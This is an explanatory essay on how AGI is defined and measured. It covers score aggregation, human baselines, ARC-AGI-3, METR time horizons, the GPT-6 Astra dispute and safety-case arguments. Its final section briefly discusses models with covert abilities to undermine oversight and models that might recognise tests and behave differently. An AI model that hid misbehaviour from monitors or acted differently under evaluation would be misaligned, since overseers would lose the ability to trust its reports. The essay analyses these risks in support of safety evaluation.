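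Half the sample scores above the median on any one of the ten faculties, but far fewer people score above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, the share would be one in eleven. A system that scored above the median on all ten would have fewer below-median faculties than the great majority of people.

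So far DeepMind has published profiles only of imaginary systems, partly because many of the tests needed to profile real ones don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports similar gaps in the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with three of their models.

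### Which people, and with how much help?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a "highly proficient" adult who has mastered everything on their list, which few real adults have. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes, including this one, lack robust comparisons with actual people. Todd worries about comparing AI with people chosen at random, because employers hire specialists. A sample of ordinary people suits testing whether a system has the faculties that most people share, but it's a poor guide to whether the system could replace a specialist such as an accountant.

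Specialists are expensive, so studies of skilled work often test only a few. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgment in designing AI experiments, paid 24 researchers to first study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. They couldn't use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results. The human baseline was the best attempt at each task, which makes it harder to beat than a typical expert. If two experts each had an independent 50% chance of outscoring a system, the better of the two would outscore it 75% of the time.

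*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, also had two people attempt each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. On most tasks, the AI system did worse than the better of the two. But the people could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the AI system. The result therefore suggests that a skilled person can still add something to the model, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a person working without AI. The AI system's score was the mean of three successful attempts, so it doesn't reflect how often the system failed to finish.

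A reader of Todd's essay argued that any definition relative to human ability is arbitrary, because what people can do depends on their tools. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. Developers can address this by stating the conditions of the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls on developers to report the human scores, the time and tools people had, how long they actually took, and any important differences from the AI's test, or to explain why they have no human baseline.

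### When a test measures something else

A test that works well for people can fail for a machine. Psychologists' tests are usually short, and many are decades old. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) warn that language models' training data probably contain these tests or close copies. A model might then solve a puzzle about someone's mistaken belief by matching it to similar puzzles, even if it can't work out what people believe in a new situation.

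Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using different ones that test the same skill. Rewording takes little effort and will catch a model that has memorised particular sentences. It probably won't catch one trained on thousands of variations of the puzzle, so private tests with new kinds of puzzles are more reliable.

A test can also measure a different ability from the one it is meant to measure. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, asks people to complete patterns of shapes. In 2025 leading models did worse at it than most people. But Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as written descriptions, which put them ahead of most people. The models' main weakness was apparently seeing the shapes rather than reasoning about them. Psychologists rarely have to worry about this, since nearly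 everyone who takes the test can see it properly.

Questionnaires about attitudes have a similar problem. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) found that language models' rankings on human psychological questionnaires did not predict their rankings on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

Even a good test gives a noisy result. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system's performance can vary widely when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps. A tester needs several runs and a margin of error before concluding that a system that scores at the 55th percentile is really above the median.

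### The model or the whole system?

Developers can work around a model's weak memory by putting a whole project into its context window (the text it can take in at once) or by giving it files to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" because they use a strength to compensate for a weakness, which makes the system seem more general than it is. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and can't hold weeks of experience, and that searching a database can't replace learning from experience. One solution they suggest is a module that keeps adjusting the model as it works.

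Burnell and colleagues care about how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A model that keeps good notes could therefore do well on memory in DeepMind's scheme, while Hendrycks and colleagues would still find a serious deficit. DeepMind's approach is better for predicting how the system will perform at work, because an employee who relies on a diary still turns up to meetings. The stricter approach of Hendrycks and colleagues is more useful for finding out what the model itself lacks.

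A test of the whole system can still exclude some tools. Burnell and colleagues note that a history test with internet access measures the ability to search rather than memory. The harness can also affect the score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that one model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

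### Why one number hides a jagged profile

A total score is most informative when abilities rise and fall together. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so we can learn a fair amount about a person from a single intelligence score. Until recently this was true of language models as well. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks in 2023–2024. The figure fell to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model's score on one of those benchmarks is now a weaker predictor of its scores on the others.

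The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

Mineault and colleagues trace jagged profiles to training data, which record what people write and do but rarely how they think. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising mate-in-one chess endgames. The models wrote working code for a board with movable pieces. Most of their failures were illegal positions, such as one with White to move and Black already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces but would have checked that the app worked. A high average score for programming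 would hide this failure.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, but they calculate a system's total score by adding the scores for its parts. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each part along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way the scores combine. The generalised mean of *n* scores, written s₁ to sₙ, is:

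$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The calculation raises every score to the power *p*, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, so strengths make up less for weaknesses. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores.

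Suppose a system scores 95 on nine faculties and 5 on the tenth.

| *p* | Type of mean | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | (9 × 95 + 5) / 10 | 86 | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost elsewhere |
| 0 | Geometric | (95⁹ × 5)^(1/10) | about 71 | Doubling one score makes up for halving another |
| −1 | Harmonic | 10 / (9/95 + 1/5) | about 34 | Strengths make up for very little of a severe weakness |
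| Toward −∞ | Minimum | lowest score | 5 | Strengths never make up for a weakness |

The harmonic mean of a set of scores works like a car's average speed over stretches of equal length. A car that covers nine stretches at 95 km/h and a tenth at 5 km/h averages only 34 km/h, because it spends about two-thirds of its time on the slow stretch. If these speeds were scores, raising the nine 95s to 100 would barely change the harmonic mean. Raising the 5 to 10 would lift it to 51, but would add only half a point to the arithmetic mean.

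Fourati's proposed score is the average height of the curve between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1, rather than its height at a single value of *p*. The example system scores about 66. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati used an earlier version of the GPT-5 results, with an arithmetic mean of 58% instead of the later 57%.

This measure is more sensitive to imbalance, but a single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the replacement were 1%, on the grounds that tests can't detect anything smaller, the geometric mean would be about 39%. The result depends heavily on how a tester treats scores that are too low to measure.

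Fourati also observes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support, since the percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends looking at the whole curve.

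### Choosing a measure for usefulness or danger

The arithmetic mean is a reasonable first guide to usefulness if people can give a system the work it does well and do the rest themselves. It makes more sense when each ability is weighted by how much it matters to the work. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields how much each of 18 abilities mattered to their jobs, and used the answers to weight six AI systems' scores on those abilities. The scores varied more between abilities than between model families, so a company choosing what to automate may learn more from a system's score on each ability than from its model family.

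Even a weighted average can't show that a system is good enough for a particular task. Prunty and colleagues use the analogy of a high jumper who reliably clears two metres and nothing higher. The jumper will fail at three metres, even if they have cleared 85% of all their past attempts. If a system has to do a whole job alone, and the job needs every ability on a list, the lowest score is more informative than the average. The harmonic mean suits work that a weak ability slows down but doesn't stop.

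Averages can also make a system look more reliable than it feels to use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a bridge whose supports are alternately two and eight metres apart. The average gap is five metres, but 80% of the walk across is over the longer gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, if a user's tasks are spread evenly, more of them will fall in the large gaps in a model's knowledge than a simple count of gaps suggests. A user who knows where those gaps are can avoid them, which is another reason to publish the profile.

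The right measure of danger depends on how the harm would happen. In misuse, a person can supply whatever the system lacks. If the example system's score of 5 were for hearing, that weakness would hardly stop it from helping someone plan a cyberattack. Every mean in the table would understate the risk, and the minimum would understate it most. Very large positive values of *p* do the opposite, because they bring the generalised mean close to the highest score, here 95. But scores for broad faculties are still too coarse to measure danger, so evaluators test dangerous abilities directly. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", a system that can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, as a separate category that could arrive before AGI.

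A system acting alone needs every ability that a harmful plan requires, so a low score on one of them, such as planning, might stop it from carrying out the plan. That protection would last only until a better harness or another model made up for the weakness. In accidents, by contrast, the weakness itself causes the harm. A hospital that used the example system for all its work would need to know which faculty scored 5, which it couldn't learn from the average of 86.

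## Where do the strongest models of 2026 stand?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the age of AGI had arguably begun. Researchers and journalists tested or disputed the claim within days, which makes Astra a good case for applying definitions and measures of AGI to a real system. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, some of which do better than Astra at real work.

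### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. He particularly emphasized computer use, because Astra can fill in forms and work through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than a person.

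In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". He said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI's arrival, and that this hadn't happened. But the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal on AGI, quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He also promised 400,000 more chips. It was his second such announcement of the year. According to TechSpot (2026), the first had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasted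 his post with a call the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the market research firm Forrester, agrees that Huang never defined AGI but criticises Marcus too. Marcus had helped develop the ten-domain definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, but here he relied on ten tasks from a bet. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had proposed those tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

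The AGI Society made a similar complaint about definitions. Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test that Astra passed, and researchers have never agreed on one. The society therefore compared Astra's results against tests proposed over the decades, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some of these tests had never been run on Astra, and for the imitation game the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

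Within days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, which outside experts had not yet examined, and Astra had then converted it into a form that a computer could check. The conversion is useful, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have produced the proof. A company can have one system that proves theorems and another with different abilities without having a single system that combines them.

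The announcement had no contractual effect. Declaring AGI could once have changed what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other, because AGI was a trigger in their agreement. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

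OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that experts who tested the model without its usual protections found that it could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-defended web browsers. That ability would call for the same precautions even without the concept of AGI.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Brockman also pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the goal, learn how the objects behave, and then plan how to reach the goal.

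ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline is probably a little tougher than a typical person's performance.

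In spring 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses and at several settings for how much it reasoned before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
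| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's model. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written for itself. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

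Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large jump. TNW had made the same mistake in its first reports.

The standard harness is better for comparing one model with another, but the choice is harder when comparing a model with people. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. However, the human players could remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably treats Astra more like a person.

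With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. Instead, leading models tend either not to learn how a game works or to learn it and then play about as efficiently as people. Astra kept track of each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

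Efficient play in these games is good evidence of an important ability, adapting to new problems. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, calls this fluid intelligence and stresses that it is only part of human intelligence. Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

By November the games could no longer separate the best models. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Other developers' models scored far lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on the games, and 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its figure for the original Astra, 99.95%, is clearly not from the standard harness. Harnesses matter for other companies' models too. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude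 Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that the company had changed five results after publication, TNW reports. Astra's reported rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considered late changes routine. Either way, a difference of two or three points in a launch announcement is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

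The large gain on ARC-AGI-3 didn't appear on every other test. OpenAI reported scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for the model it replaced on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was already available, scored 65.7.

### Results from paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra.

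A model can equal the professionals without scoring 100%. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects, judges would rate each one's work at least as good as the other's in half the cases or more. Fable 5.2 is therefore closer to equality than 41.3% may suggest, while Astra is a long way off. How close Fable 5.2 is depends on the quality of the human work in the index. If that work was better than usual, even a typical freelancer might score below 50%.

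Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. That was the highest score of the models listed, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 31.4% and more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than any group of workers. The same is true of its result in computer use, the skill that Brockman singled out. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

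The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

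The mistakes in the research tasks are more informative than the averages. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves wouldn't have helped much. The tasks were a small sample from one organisation, whose staff set the standard, but these weaknesses would matter in most research jobs.

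METR found something similar in the same month when it asked models to design new tests for AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses what to study next.

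This may also explain why Fable 5.2 could match a professional on two in five freelance projects but fell short on all of Epoch's tasks. A freelance project usually comes with a brief and ends with a deliverable, while an employee often has to work out what the brief should be.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results.

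METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks and calculates a typical time for each task from their successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%.

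The two can be very far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only about 70 minutes. The gap depends on how steep the curve is. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness, the predicted chance of success is:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

The 80% horizon is *h*₅₀ divided by 4^(1/β). With a β of 2, it would be half the 50% horizon, or six hours for Opus 4.6. The model's actual figures imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very shallow. Its chance of success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, but also rises slowly as they get shorter.

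| Predicted chance of success | Length of task for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 60% | about 6 hours |
| 70% | about 3 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |

(METR's figures are the ones for 50% and 80%; the others follow from the curve through those two points.)

The curve is shallow because task length only roughly predicts how hard a task is for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it succeeded therefore depended mostly on the task. Users could rely on it for some fairly long jobs if they knew which tasks it always completed, but otherwise they would have to check everything.

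In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, how long a task takes people has almost no relation to how hard it is for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that ability does not increase steadily when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate.

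The longest horizons are also the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. When METR (2026) introduced the task set, it acknowledged that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from real attempts, and that the rest were estimates.

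The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% figure by as much as 35% or double the 80% figure. Either change would bring the two figures considerably closer together.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

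A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day and a half of an employee's work. METR's human testers came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer scored it.

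*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that there is a huge difference between the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those implied by companies' own use of AI. Extending METR's scale to newer models using their benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the 80% horizon implied by what OpenAI has published about its staff's use of AI (about 12 minutes), and 177 times the equivalent figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

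The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation that METR never measured, so part of the gap may come from the method. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for any model, and that Anthropic, which publishes less data, may be well ahead. Even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone deciding how much work to leave unchecked. Models can be very good at long, well-specified programming tasks and still be unreliable at short, ordinary research tasks.

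### Which definitions of AGI do the models meet?

The results give different answers for different definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the level of an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks | Met since at least 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Disputed; nobody has run a full test |
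| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most economically valuable work | Not met |
| METR's definition | Able to take over nearly all non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Probably not met; no published total for the newest models |
| ARC Prize | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Shown only for one set of games |
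| Legg's minimal AGI | Can do every cognitive task that people can typically do | Untested |

The models most clearly fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is awkward for Brockman because OpenAI is his own company. Astra matched professionals on only about a fifth of freelance projects. Fable 5.2 does much better but still falls short, and freelance projects are probably among the easier kinds of work to hand over. OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", is too vague to rule these models out. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans it refers to and what AI must be smarter at.

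Johnson doesn't think Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But that would mean nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI, not that it isn't. The charter's definition is imprecise in many ways, but the models still fail it by a wide margin.

It is less clear whether the strongest models qualify as Competent AGI. Forrester judged that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent", which would put Astra at about this level. The best models are far above the median skilled adult in mathematics and many programming tasks, but apparently below the median professional at much freelance work. Whether they reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks depends on which tasks are counted, and Morris and colleagues never listed them.

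Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory the main obstacle. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and OpenAI has since worked on the problem from outside the model. In OpenAI's coding software, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work when its context window fills up. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its internal settings or by writing things down, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. Astra would get credit for good notes under DeepMind's scheme, but under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme it could get much better at long jobs and gain few points.

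Astra has also shown only part of what ARC Prize's definition requires, because one set of games is a small sample of "any skill". Learning a new job over several months would be a better test.

The workplace results are least relevant to Legg's definition of minimal AGI, because most people couldn't do Epoch's research or design a useful test for METR. Walsh was confident that researchers could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Failing one such task would disqualify Astra, but he didn't name any. Legg's test calls for a months-long search for such failures, and nobody has published one for Astra or its successors.

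## Why might a system below human level need different safety measures?

Nobody has shown whether the strongest models of 2026 match typical people at every cognitive task, but companies still have to choose safeguards for them. Safety researchers have four main reasons for treating weaker systems differently from stronger ones.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | A system can contribute to a harm only if it has the abilities that the harm requires. This system lacks them. | It needs no safeguard against that harm. |
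| Supervision | People keep a system safe by noticing and correcting bad work. They can do this reliably only if they understand the work, and they understand less of it as the system pulls ahead. | A system far ahead of its supervisors needs safeguards that don't rely on them checking its work directly. |
| Recoverable mistakes | People make technology safer by studying its failures. They can survive the failures of a weak system, but perhaps not the first serious failure of a much stronger one. | Safeguards for the stronger system have to work the first time. |
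| Feedback | A system that can do AI research could bring stronger systems sooner. Preparing for those systems takes time. | Preparations have to start before such a system is in use. |

Only the supervision argument compares a system with people, and it uses the people who check the system's work rather than typical adults. The other arguments depend on what a system could do to the world or to the pace of research, so they probably don't all imply the same threshold.

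### When a system can't do the harm

The logic of the inability argument is hard to fault. A chess program can't help anyone make a weapon, so nobody needs to stop it from doing so. But it is difficult to show that a much broader system lacks a particular ability.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list what a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and one based on inability has six parts:

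1. A red team, whose job is to look for ways to cause harm, identifies strategies that users or the system could follow if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. That training reliably draws out whatever ability the system has.
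5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and the system itself.

Clymer and colleagues expect the last part to be difficult, because a red team is unlikely to find the best harness for every task. For example, a developer who had tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with only the standard harness would have seriously underestimated it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could either argue that better harnesses will add only a little, or track them and reassess the system as they improve.

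If all six parts hold, a developer doesn't need to know what the system tends to do or whether its users are honest. The alternatives require developers to show more. In a control argument, the system could do harm, but the measures around it prevent this. In a trustworthiness argument, the system could do harm but reliably won't. In a deference argument, people rely on credible AI advisers to judge whether other systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments in this order as AI becomes more powerful.

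*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that, when it was written, no well-established methods could support the later arguments, and nobody had tested them under real conditions. Developers would come to depend on these arguments just as the stakes rose. Inability therefore gives developers time to improve them, and how much time depends on how fast models improve.

### How much Anthropic relies on inability

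Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how this works for current models. The part on misalignment (an AI system acting against what people intend) begins with the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The claim also supports much of what the company concludes about how its models tend to behave, because if a model can't hide bad behaviour, finding none is good evidence that there is none.

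Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If monitoring would reveal such a flaw 90% of the time, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1%. If the model is good at hiding the flaw and monitoring would reveal it only 20% of the time, a clean result is little evidence of safety, because the chance only falls to about 8%.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but will become less likely to hold. He is less impressed by the evidence, because it comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic lists this worry among its report's limitations and acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. It accepts that if the claim were false, many of its other claims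 would fail too.

Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and expected to have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August the rating was "low". According to Mowshowitz, the August report's arguments alone supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

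In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August rating, with a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

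The review points to a problem for Anthropic. If limited ability is the main thing keeping risk low, the company is removing its best protection by making its models more capable.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because that evidence relied on a small staff survey. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The absence of reports can confirm that a release was safe, but it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, because that evidence only accumulates afterward.

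### When people can check the work

The supervision argument has an exception, because people can often check work they couldn't have done. A diner can tell that a meal is bad without being able to cook, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whoever or whatever found it. How difficult work is to supervise depends on how hard it is to check, which can differ from how hard it is to do.

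Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman system, so they used a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the large one had closed:

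$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{large model trained on weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model trained on correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

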